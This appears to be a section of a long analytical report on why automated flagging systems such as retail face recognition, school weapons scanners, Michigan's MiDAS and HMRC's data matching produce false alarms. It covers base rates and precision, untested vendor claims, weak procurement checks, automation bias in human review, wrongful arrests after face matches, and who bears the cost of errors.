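Vendors and deployers often publish figures that make the base-rate calculation look unnecessary. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) reports that police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces over five months in 2026 and gave an error rate of 0.00065%, based on nine incorrect alerts. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) reports 292 alerts in total, so about 3% of the alerts were wrong. That figure is less flattering but still good, and the police would have lost little by leading with it.

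The campaign group Big Brother Watch contrasts the Metropolitan Police's earlier figure of one false match per 6,000 faces with a study of some of the force's deployments, in which 14 of the 22 matches that led to a stop were wrong. In South Wales, 2,825 of 3,140 matches were false. These are old results from older software, but they show that a system can have a tiny false-match rate per face and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm.

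The share of all checks that a system gets right is even more misleading. In the right-hand column of the first table, the software misses 10 listed people and wrongly flags 1,000 others in a million visits, so it is right 99.9% of the time. If the shop switched off the cameras, it would miss all 100 listed people but flag nobody, so it would be right 99.99% of the time.

Some published accuracy figures seem to be thresholds for the similarity score, not error rates. Foodstuffs' system sent an alert when it found a match with "at least 90 percent accuracy", according to Supermarket News' *FSNI Facial Recognition Trial Ends*. Biometric Update reported a "minimum accuracy of 92.5 percent" for a later trial in the South Island. A score of 90% means that the software rates two pictures as very alike, not that nine in ten such matches are correct. In the North Island, staff confirmed only 69%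 of matches.

Vendors can reasonably leave out the precision because they can't know it. It depends on the deployer's customers and watchlist as much as on the software, while the false-positive rate allows a fair comparison between products. Official guidance uses the false-positive rate for a similar reason. The College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, defines the false alert rate as a share of everyone who passes the camera, and suggests that it should usually be below 1 in 1,000. A deployment right at that limit could have a precision of 47% or 8%, as the first table shows. Only the deployer can find out which, so if it treats the vendor's figure as the answer, nobody calculates the precision.

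### Nobody counts the false alarms

Deployers need an estimate of the base rate to do the calculation in advance, and a record of which flags were right to check it later. They often had neither. Consumer NZ reports that Foodstuffs had used face recognition in some stores since at least 2018. New Zealand's deputy privacy commissioner, Liz MacPherson, said her office had asked whether the company had recorded how well the technology kept people safe, and "It appears they haven't". Rite Aid's employees left most of their alerts unresolved. HMRC's exercise had no single owner who would have had to explain a bad result.

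By contrast, the College of Policing tells British police forces to record the hit rate and the false alert rate and report both to a senior officer responsible for the operation. Neither rate is the precision, but the records make it easy to calculate. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* has one row per deployment, a record simple enough for a shop to keep. On December 12, 2025, cameras in the city center scanned 40,766 faces and compared them with a watchlist of 9,233. Of the 15 alerts, the force lists 13 as true and confirmed, two as true but unconfirmed and none as false, which puts the day's precision between 87% and 100%.

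A deployer can do the calculation without knowing the exact base rate, which it usually can't know before launch. It can try a range of plausible values, as the first table does with two. This takes very little work, and it's important to know if the system looks acceptable only at the most optimistic base rate. The deployer can also check a random sample by hand, as HMRC did in its pilot with 200,000 claimants.

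The evidence for these explanations is indirect. The experiments show that individuals misjudge precision, and the case records show that organizations did not measure it, but neither shows a manager deciding to skip the calculation. The lack of records is probably the most important cause of errors that last for years, because base-rate neglect and flattering figures can mislead a deployer at launch, but a weekly count of false alarms would soon correct the mistake.

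### When low precision is acceptable

Defenders of such systems can reply that low precision is normal in medicine, and that nobody calls breast cancer screening reckless. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* calculates that a mammogram's precision is about 9% under typical assumptions (a base rate of 1%, a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 9%). In Germany, 2.7 million women attended screening in 2011. *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* reports that clinics recalled 8.6% of the 800,000 first-time attendees and 3.2% of the others, or about 130,000 women in all. Most of them probably did not have cancer but still went through an anxious wait and another examination, which the program accepts in order to find the few who did.

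The reply is right in principle. Following up every flag is worthwhile if

P × B > (1 − P) × H,

where P is the precision, B the benefit of following up a correct flag, and H the harm and cost of following up a false one. At a precision of 47%, B has to be only slightly larger than H. At 8% it has to be 11 times as large, which is easy if H is a second look at two photographs and B is stopping a violent offender. There also have to be some correct flags. The British Transport Police had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces by September 2026 without making an arrest directly from face recognition, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The lone false alert did little harm, but there was no benefit to set against the cost.

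Screening also works because the follow-up is a better test. If a second check keeps 95% of the 90 true alerts in the first table and only 5% of the 1,000 false ones, about 86 true and 50 false alerts remain, and precision rises from 8% to 63%. This requires the second check to use evidence that the first did not. An employee who compares the same two pictures may be fooled by the same resemblance, but asking the customer's name could settle the matter.

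Low precision is therefore acceptable if the follow-up does little harm to innocent people, can reliably clear them, and comes before any penalty. Since March 2026, HMRC has asked for proof of residence before suspending a payment, which comes much closer to meeting these conditions than its first rollout did. Michigan sent its questionnaire before imposing a penalty, but the questionnaire could not reliably clear innocent people because MiDAS treated a failure to reply as an admission of guilt. In a shop, staff can compare the pictures without harming the customer, but telling the customer to leave in front of others is already a penalty.

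Even in medicine, people sometimes act on a first test without waiting for a second. The survey by Morgan and colleagues asked health practitioners about treatment in several scenarios. In one, a 65-year-old man had bacteria in his urine but no pain or difficulty urinating, and his chance of having an infection that needed treatment was at most about 8%. The median respondent estimated 80%, and 71% would have prescribed antibiotics. Deployers who believe that an AI system's flags are almost certainly right similarly see little point in a second check, so they are the least likely to insist on one even though they need it most.

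## Why do buyers accept accuracy claims they have not tested?

A buyer might get its confidence in a system's accuracy from the vendor, but Rite Aid's first face recognition vendor did not vouch for its product. Its contract, quoted in the FTC's complaint, stated in capital letters that the vendor made "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability of the product". Some of its alerts carried a notice that put "the entire risk as to the quality and performance" of the information on the user. The second vendor's alerts described a match as "PROBABLE" and advised discretion. If the FTC is right that Rite Aid asked neither vendor for test results, its mistake was more that it bought the systems without asking for any accuracy claim than that it believed an untested one.

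Software vendors often use such terms, and they don't mean that a product is bad. Under US commercial law, a sale of goods normally includes an implied promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but the seller can exclude that promise with words such as "as is". Rite Aid's vendor had a fair reason to include a disclaimer, because the number of false alerts depended heavily on Rite Aid's own cameras, photographs and watchlist. The vendor had told Rite Aid that photo quality was "extremely important". A disclaimer shifts the risk of errors to the deployer, which makes sense if the deployer then tests the system in the conditions where it will be used. Rite Aid took on the risk without measuring it, and much of the harm fell on customers, who were not party to the contract.

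The contract moves risk to the buyer, but the sales pitch reassures them. Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use AI to look for weapons, and more than 800 American schools have them. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. Its contracts generally committed schools for several years. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. When Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023, it told users that the scanners would still miss some knives, set off more false alarms and perhaps need more staff. A school could have found this trade-off before signing by carrying a few knives and laptops through a scanner.

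### Who could have run the test?

Many buyers have nobody who can judge a test result. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities about how they buy AI. Five of the cities could not develop AI systems themselves. A privacy manager said her department asks vendors for statistics such as R-squared, a measure of how well a model fits the data, but can't judge the answers: "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" Template questionnaires for vendors don't help her, because their designers deliberately left each city to decide what error rate is acceptable. Another city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give residents false information. The sample leans toward large cities, and employees of small ones were more likely to feel they lacked the necessary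 expertise, so the typical American city is probably worse prepared than these seven.

The interviewees also disagreed about who should test the systems. Seven of the 19 thought the vendor should monitor performance after launch, although a vendor has little reason to look for results that would embarrass it. Four had evaluated systems on their own. One worked in a department that had bought a gunshot detection system. The vendor supplied neither evaluations nor advice on how to do one, so the department came up with its own measures.

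This explanation fits small cities better than it fits Rite Aid, a national chain with an executive in charge of information security. It also accounts better for a failure to interpret an R-squared, which takes training, than for a failure to count how many alerts in a pilot pointed to the wrong person, which takes only basic record-keeping.

### What purchasing rules check

Rite Aid did have rules for vetting vendors. From November 2016 at the latest, four years into its use of face recognition, a new vendor had to summarize its technology, hand over any security assessments and explain its internal controls. The head of information security then had to evaluate the technology and review the contract, which was supposed to cover computer viruses, data breaches and the encryption of card payments. As the FTC describes them, these rules did not require anyone to ask whether the product worked.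 They closely follow a 2010 FTC order, which settled charges that Rite Aid had failed to protect personal information and required it to choose vendors that could keep such data safe. Rite Aid had built its checks around the kind of harm that had already got it into trouble. (The FTC alleges that it often skipped those checks too.)

City governments have a similar gap. Johnson and colleagues found that city technology staff typically review a product's security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. In one city, ten evaluators scored each proposal on criteria such as the project plan and the qualifications of the vendor's team. Reviewers can often assume that ordinary software does what its programmers intended, but they can't assume this of a system that will wrongly flag some innocent people even when it runs as designed. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment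 and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, likewise argue that government purchasing covers cost, vendor stability and contract performance but not the risks specific to AI. They base this on a reading of the literature and did not study any purchases.

Cities acquire many AI systems without even these checks. Employees can buy low-cost items with a government payment card, without inviting bids or negotiating a contract, and the same exemption usually covers free tools and donations. One interviewee's city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. The data analysis company Palantir donated its predictive policing technology to New Orleans. Vendors also add AI features to software that a city already uses, so the city makes no new purchase. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities in these ways, although they base this on interviews rather than a count.

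A procurement director said that the price limits exist to sort purchases by risk. Price works tolerably as a guide to risk for office furniture, but the harm from a flagging system depends on how many people it checks and what happens to those it flags, and neither has much to do with price. Three of the seven cities had responded by setting up a separate review for AI tools, which can cover free tools as well as expensive ones.

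Cities that took the formal route had to sign a contract before they could use a system that the vendor kept behind a paywall, and several employees regretted the terms once problems appeared. One city struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract allowed it five phone calls.

### What vendors will disclose

Buyers who ask vendors for evidence of accuracy often get little. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 American public bodies, has a standard form with 23 open questions for AI vendors, including how they measure performance and what the current results are. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 vendors and officials for *Disclosure or Marketing?*. Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, but 21 of the 39 forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure without giving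 a figure. Other vendors gave a number nobody could interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". One answered the question about performance with the time its product saved in writing reports. None had used a public dataset, which would have let buyers compare products.

Some of the vendors' reasons were defensible. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, where competitors as well as customers can read them. Several vendors saw the form mainly as advertising, and one said of its methods, "that's our edge." Others had built their product on another company's model and didn't know what data had gone into it.

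Trade secrecy is a decent reason to withhold training data or prompts, but a poor reason to withhold an error rate, since a competitor can't copy a product from knowing how often it is wrong. Vendors still used secrecy to withhold performance information. One told an interviewee of Johnson and colleagues that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". She canceled the purchase, which she could do because her city's policy required an AI review and gave her the authority to refuse. Reviewers in other cities had no such authority, and many purchases went ahead without the information. A deployer can also test a system without knowing how it works inside. Rite Aid did not need source code to notice that an image from the Bronx was setting off alerts in Los Angeles.

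### Do organizations copy each other?

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations imitate others in their field when they are unsure what works, which makes them more alike but not necessarily better. There is little direct evidence that buyers of flagging systems do this, though they seem to. The best evidence is about piggybacking, the officials' term for adopting a contract that another government has already negotiated. A city that piggybacks often negotiates no terms of its own, so any new clause it has drafted about accuracy or monitoring doesn't apply. This shows that cities reuse each other's contracts, but not that they buy a system because their neighbors did.

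Relying on another buyer is sensible if that buyer tested the product, but otherwise ten cities can end up with the same system without any of them having tested it. Evolv says it has consistently encouraged customers to do their own testing and talk to other users, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. But other users' experience is limited evidence. In *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman quote the security director of the Niagara Falls schools, who credited the scanners with preventing major incidents. Such incidents are so rare in any one district that most districts without scanners could also report none.

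Another buyer's records are better evidence of accuracy than its opinion. Dorchester County, Maryland, recorded 145,460 scans in seven months, with 33,515 alerts and 123 weapons verified by staff. About 23% of scans set off an alert, and the precision was 0.4%, or one verified weapon for every 272 alerts. Cera and Koppelman write for a publisher whose affiliated fund held Evolv shares, but they got these figures through a public records request, and the figures are unfavorable to the company. The figures don't include weapons that the scanners missed. To find those, someone has to carry weapons through on purpose, as law enforcement officers did for a school district in Madera before its safety director decided he was satisfied.

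### When the vendor has to answer for its claims

Evolv settled with the FTC without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection or false alarms without competent and reliable evidence. It also let some schools cancel their contracts. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners after more than 45 days of use, presumably because they had already had a chance to judge the product. Holyoak (2024), an FTC commissioner, supported the complaint but opposed the right to cancel. Evolv replied that the FTC had challenged only its past marketing, not the core efficacy of its products.

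Evolv (2025) announced that five of the 65 school customers that could cancel did so. This weakens the idea that sales claims had fooled the schools, since nearly all of them stayed after a federal agency had told them the claims were misleading. Some may have been reluctant to write off the money. According to NBC Chicago, a district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools, and the scanners found five knives and repeatedly flagged laptops. But staying can also be reasonable. At Dorchester's precision, finding one weapon takes about 270 needless searches, which plenty of parents would accept. An email among Dorchester's administrators suggests another motive: "Doing nothing was NOT an option." A buyer who feels that way may not examine the accuracy claim closely.

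The FTC's case against IntelliVision, a face recognition company, concerned claims that a buyer could have checked without running any tests. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence that its software worked with "zero gender or racial bias" or was among the most accurate on the market. The company had also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and computer-made variants of them. NIST publishes the results of its tests, which undermined the accuracy claims, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. The FTC has since made its order final.

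Both cases depended on what the vendor had claimed. A regulator has much weaker grounds for acting against a vendor that makes no promises and disclaims all responsibility. In the pharmacy case, the FTC sued Rite Aid and not its two vendors.

People wrongly accused by a system can sue the companies that built it, as claimants in Michigan did over MiDAS. The state's unemployment agency began developing the software with private contractors in 2011 and wanted it to decide as many parts of a claim as possible, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Two of the contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, asked the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan to dismiss the case. They argued that MiDAS had not decided the plaintiffs' cases entirely by itself and that the injuries were not fairly traceable to the two companies. Facewatch made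 much the same argument when it blamed shop staff.

The judge denied the motion, which let the case continue but did not make the contractors liable. The Sixth Circuit (2023), the federal appeals court for the region, also ruled on the case, but the two companies were involved only in an appeal by a woman who wanted to join the lawsuit. Neither decision settled how much responsibility a contractor bears for a system that a government agency asked for and then misused.

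### Systems that nobody sold

Trusting a vendor is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of failure. Government officials designed Robodebt and HMRC's travel-data exercise themselves and could read every rule, yet both agencies took money from people who were entitled to it. Plainfield bought PredPol without measuring its results, but little harm seems to have followed, mainly because officers hardly used it.

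Buying a system may still make failure more likely than building one in-house. Two government schemes are too few to tell, and a fair comparison would need to include the bought and in-house systems that worked, which rarely make the news.

The homemade systems did have something like a vendor, however. Australia's ministers approved Robodebt based on a proposal from their own officials, much like a buyer listening to a sales pitch. According to the country's anti-corruption commission, one of those officials had misled the colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet. HMRC kept relying on the good figures from its pilot after it had changed the system that the pilot had tested, which made it more like a buyer who relies on a vendor's test results from somewhere else.

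The Home Office warned HMRC that travel data were only a starting point, and Rite Aid's second vendor gave similar advice with every "probable" match. Both suppliers expected someone to look into a match before acting on it, but neither HMRC nor Rite Aid had made sure that anyone would.

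## Why does human review disappear or fail?

A deployer can lose the benefit of human review by cutting reviewers to save money, offering review only after the penalty has taken effect, or keeping reviewers who approve nearly everything the system flags. All three happened at Michigan's unemployment agency. The agency later rechecked its fraud findings by hand, so its records also provide a rare estimate of how much a reviewer helps.

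### Michigan's missing investigators

The agency laid off hundreds of fraud investigators when it introduced MiDAS, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. Checking the software's findings would have taken far fewer people. In about 22 months, MiDAS made 40,195 unappealed fraud findings without human involvement, or roughly 1,800 a month. If each took two hours to check, which is a guess, 23 full-time investigators could have done this work. The agency later had to recheck every finding anyway. HMRC similarly saved effort by dropping its employment check.

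People could still appeal, but only after the finding, and some learned of it too late. Brian Russell, an electrician, first heard of his case when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. He told Undark that he called the agency "probably hundreds of times" and, when he got through, learned he had missed the deadline. (State auditors found that about 90% of the 260,000 calls in one month of 2014 went unanswered.) A judge eventually dismissed the charge, but by then Russell had declared bankruptcy and gone without some of his diabetes treatment.

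Claimants appealed only about 7% of the fraud cases. The agency later reversed most of the others, so most of the people it had wrongly accused got no review until lawyers and politicians forced one.

### How much did an investigator help?

MiDAS decided some cases automatically and sent others to an investigator. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 computer-only findings and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). If the 44% rate had applied to both groups, the agency would have had about 16,500 fewer findings to reverse.

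That suggests that investigators prevented many errors but doesn't prove it, because MiDAS did not choose their cases at random. MiDAS mostly decided alone when a claimant had not replied, so the investigators' cases came with better evidence. The agency later withdrew the findings based on a claimant's silence, whether or not the person had cheated, so the 85% partly measures how often the agency lacked proof. The agency said that in most of its reversals, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud.

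Both groups also include only cases that ended in a fraud finding. If an investigator looked at a flag and cleared the claimant, the case appears in neither group. This omission could make the comparison understate the value of investigators, while the difference in evidence probably makes it overstate that value.

The 44% also needs explaining, because a person had looked at those cases. Partway through the recheck, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explained why it had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 staff-handled findings examined so far. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter. Investigators had accepted this estimate as evidence and so repeated the computer's mistake. Excluding those cases, the agency reversed about 20% of the findings. In another 15% of the reversals, staff reached the claimant and learned something new, which the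 first investigator might also have done.

The agency's employees could recognize a bad finding when their job was to look for one. In 2015 it pulled back 8,500 cases that were waiting for a judge and had its own staff review them first. FOX 17 (2015) reported that the staff upheld fraud in 582 of the first 7,328 cases, or 8%. That share is very low, even though contested findings were probably weaker than average.

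The agency responded by requiring a person to be involved in every case, and confirmed this in a court agreement (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Judging by the 44%, this was a large improvement but not enough without better evidence.

### How strongly do people defer to a machine?

Reviewers can defer to a machine even when they have good evidence in front of them. One of the largest measured effects comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

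| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The figures don't predict error rates in a clinic, because a real product would probably make fewer than 12 errors in 40 and the researchers had deliberately won the radiologists' trust first.

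Several experiments have had people compare two pictures of a face, as shop staff and detectives must. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a picture of a perpetrator with three candidates whom face recognition had supposedly found. Each candidate came with a randomly assigned confidence score or biographical detail. Participants thought the candidate with the high score looked most like the perpetrator. A detail that suggested guilt had the same effect, and participants also misidentified that candidate as the perpetrator most often.

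People are swayed by earlier decisions from other people as well as from machines. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) told some of their 376 volunteers that an earlier decision about two faces came from a computer, and told others that it came from a person. The decision swayed both groups. A second human reviewer is therefore a weak safeguard if they already know the first reviewer's conclusion.

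Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and overrule the system when it is right. People misjudge 10% to 30% of unfamiliar face pairs in standard tests, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. In earlier work by the same researchers, people working with a simulated face recognition system did worse than the system alone, because they overruled correct decisions and missed real errors. Good software may compare two clear pictures better than the person checking it, but the person can check other facts, such as where the suspect was that day.

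The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI. Michigan's investigators could also avoid extra effort by accepting an averaged wage, since the alternative was to get a weekly breakdown from an employer, and employers often didn't cooperate.

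Other studies have found small effects or none. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified something themselves, then saw advice, some of it wrong. The two groups switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at rates of 9.0% and 3.9%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field.

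Expertise doesn't guarantee good review, since the radiologists were experts too. But the pattern is a problem for most of the deployers in this history, because a shop assistant or temporary worker with a stack of flags is more like the online workers than the experts.

### Arrests after a face recognition match

Police departments usually tell detectives that a face recognition match is only a lead. Washington Post reporters found 23 American departments with records detailed enough to show what detectives did next. Fifteen had arrested people with no independent evidence linking them to the crime, according to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*. Most of those arrests broke the department's own rules, the reporters wrote in their Online Journalism Awards entry, *Arrested by AI*. The count covers departments, not arrests, and some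 of the people arrested may have been guilty.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after software matched a security camera image to his driver's license photo. They held him for about 30 hours. Police had put his picture in a photo lineup, where a witness chose it, but had not looked for any other evidence against him. The ACLU, which represented him, says in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the city had no policy on face recognition when its police ran the search.

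A photo lineup is a poor check on face recognition. The software picks the person in its database who looks most like the culprit, and police then fill the lineup with people chosen to resemble that person rather than the culprit. Even if he is innocent, he is likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a match has a 25% chance of being right and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If they would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, a positive identification multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 and raises the chance to 67%. If they would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, it multiplies the odds by only 1.2 and raises the chance to 29%. A detective who gives the second identification as much weight as the first will badly overestimate the evidence against the suspect.

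The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) makes this argument on behalf of Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, whom police arrested in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. No court has tried these allegations. A sergeant at another agency, apparently using phone photos of a screen showing security footage, had reported a "93% match" with Dillon, which was a similarity score rather than a probability.

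Dillon alleges that the officer in charge checked further but ignored the results. The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. A search of license plate cameras found no sign of his vehicles in the county. Dillon told the officer on the phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. None of this reached the judge who signed the warrant. The manager had picked Dillon from a lineup, but police never showed any photographs to the child. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

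Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent more than five months in custody in 2025 over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighboring West Fargo had run the photo on a suspect's fake ID through their own software, which matched it to Lipps. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the bank's surveillance photos, Police Chief Dave Zibolski said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). He pointed out that a fake ID may not show the person using it, so even a perfect match might not have identified the thief.

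According to Lipps's lawyers, detectives never checked whether she had been in North Dakota. In her $10 million lawsuit, she states that bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Part of her detention also involved alleged probation violations in Tennessee. The prosecutor's office had reviewed the case before charging her, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026), but a second office can't catch an error if it works from the same file. West Fargo's police had the same lead in their own case and decided it was not enough to charge anyone.

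Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024. Asking about his whereabouts would have cleared him too, since prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges that the detective violated department policy by relying solely on face recognition, which the detective denies doing. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed and ruled that police may not arrest someone on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

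The ACLU counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by July 2026, and more than half involved a lineup. The true number is probably higher, because the count doesn't include people who plead guilty or never learn about the software.

### Detroit's rules

Williams settled with Detroit in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules that a federal court can enforce for four years, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The city did not admit liability.

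Under the rules described in ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024), detectives may not hold a lineup based on a facial recognition match alone, and a match plus a lineup is not enough for a warrant. Witnesses see one photo at a time, must state how confident they are, and may not be told that software was involved. Two supervisors must approve a warrant request.

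The directive attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) sets other rules that apply before a detective gets a name. The unit that runs the searches must refuse a request if the picture is unsuitable or if the crime is neither a serious violent crime nor a home invasion. Two examiners and a supervisor must agree on a lead, and they must report how many other photos of the same person are in the database. The ACLU explains that the software searched these photos but did not return them as possible matches. If it returned one photo of the suspect but not four others, the match is probably a coincidence.

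Fargo's response was narrower. Its temporary order, summarized in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), restricts who may request a search and which agencies may run it, and requires a commander to approve and track each search. None of its five requirements requires detectives to find independent evidence, the step missing in Lipps's case. Zibolski also promised training and said a commander might now suggest further steps.

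### Can a review requirement make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He argued that people mostly can't notice when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it, as the policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems easier to adopt. An agency can point to the human as a safeguard, and both the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green proposed that agencies should have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that people can oversee it as intended. The public or its representatives would then approve or reject the plan.

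Part of Green's evidence comes from his own experiments. In one, he and Chen gave participants a defendant's case file with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in participants' decisions, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

One reply is that imperfect review is better than none. Michigan's investigators let many errors through, but the findings made without them were far worse. Another is that the experiments understate what trained people can do in their own field, as the four studies that found no automation bias suggest. The legal scholar Johann Laux extends Green's argument more than he rebuts it. He accepts that overseers are unreliable but wants to design institutions to account for this, for example by having several people decide together and limiting how long each serves.

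Green is right about rules that merely mention a human. Jacksonville Beach's police had a written policy that matches were "strictly investigative leads", but according to the complaint, the policy did not tell officers what evidence they needed before seeking a warrant. Such a policy protects the department more than the suspect. Sainsbury's and Facewatch likewise defended their system by citing a manager's review, after that review had failed. Review may still work in some deployments, and a deployer can test whether it does in a pilot, much as Green proposes.

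### When review works

Effective human review depends most on independent evidence, which Michigan's investigators lacked when they relied on averaged wages. Reviewers should also form an opinion before seeing the system's score or a colleague's verdict.

Reviewers need enough time to gather independent evidence, and a deployer can calculate beforehand whether they will have that time. If a system produces 200 flags a day and a proper check takes 30 minutes, the checks take 100 hours a day, which is more than 12 reviewers can complete in eight-hour shifts. A deployer with three reviewers has to flag fewer cases or accept that most checks will be superficial.

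Training is necessary, but the evidence for it is weaker. Rite Aid never taught its staff to compare faces, and teaching them would have been very unlikely to do harm. But even the most experienced radiologists followed wrong advice about half the time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of a system's reasoning don't reliably help either, and can make people trust a wrong answer more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests teaching users how well to expect a system to perform, which the deployer can do only after measuring its performance.

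Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. Detroit's examiners have to reject an unsuitable picture, so they don't need to justify the refusal to a detective. Lawyers for claimants in Michigan say that when a claimant's account conflicted with the employer's, the software automatically used the employer's, so nobody could decide otherwise.

Finally, the deployer should record how often reviewers reject a flag. If P is the system's precision, r the share of false flags that reviewers reject, and w the share of correct flags that they wrongly reject, the rejection rate is

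d = (1 − P) × r + P × w.

Suppose a careful check of a random sample shows that 70% of a system's flags are correct, but reviewers reject only 3% of all flags. The reviewers then catch at most 0.03 ÷ 0.3 = 10% of the false flags, and fewer if they also reject some correct ones. The deployer needs the sample as well as the rejection rate, because a low rejection rate could also mean that the system is accurate. The deployer can also measure the share of false flags that reviewers catch directly, by mixing some flags it knows to be false into their ordinary work.

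## Who gains, who pays for the errors, and why do warnings go unheeded?

Mixing a few known false flags into a reviewer's work costs very little, and many other safeguards are cheap too. A deployer may still skip them if other people pay for its errors. Suppose a safeguard costs C and prevents n errors, each of which does harm worth h. The safeguard is worth having if

C < n × h.

This is Learned Hand's rule again, with everyone's losses included in h. But a deployer that looks only at its own budget will add the safeguard only if

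C < n × k,

where k is what one error costs the deployer itself. A customer's humiliation or a family's missed rent is part of h but not of k. Rite Aid's list of risks, which named only media attention and customer acceptance, was in effect a list of what belonged in k. If errors also bring in money, k can be negative, and the deployer then loses money on every error it prevents.

HMRC's first rollout shows how far apart the two sums can be. The payroll check that HMRC dropped would have spared 5,327 families a suspension. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking each of the 23,794 matches takes ten minutes of staff time at £20 an hour, and that a suspension does £100 of harm to a family. The check would then cost about £79,000 and prevent about £530,000 of harm. But by April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation, or 23 pence for each family whose payments it wrongly stopped. At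 that rate, the 5,327 avoidable suspensions cost it about £1,200 in compensation. HMRC also handled nearly one phone call per enquiry, which at ten minutes a call adds about £17,000 for the needless enquiries, so the check would still cost HMRC far more than it saved.

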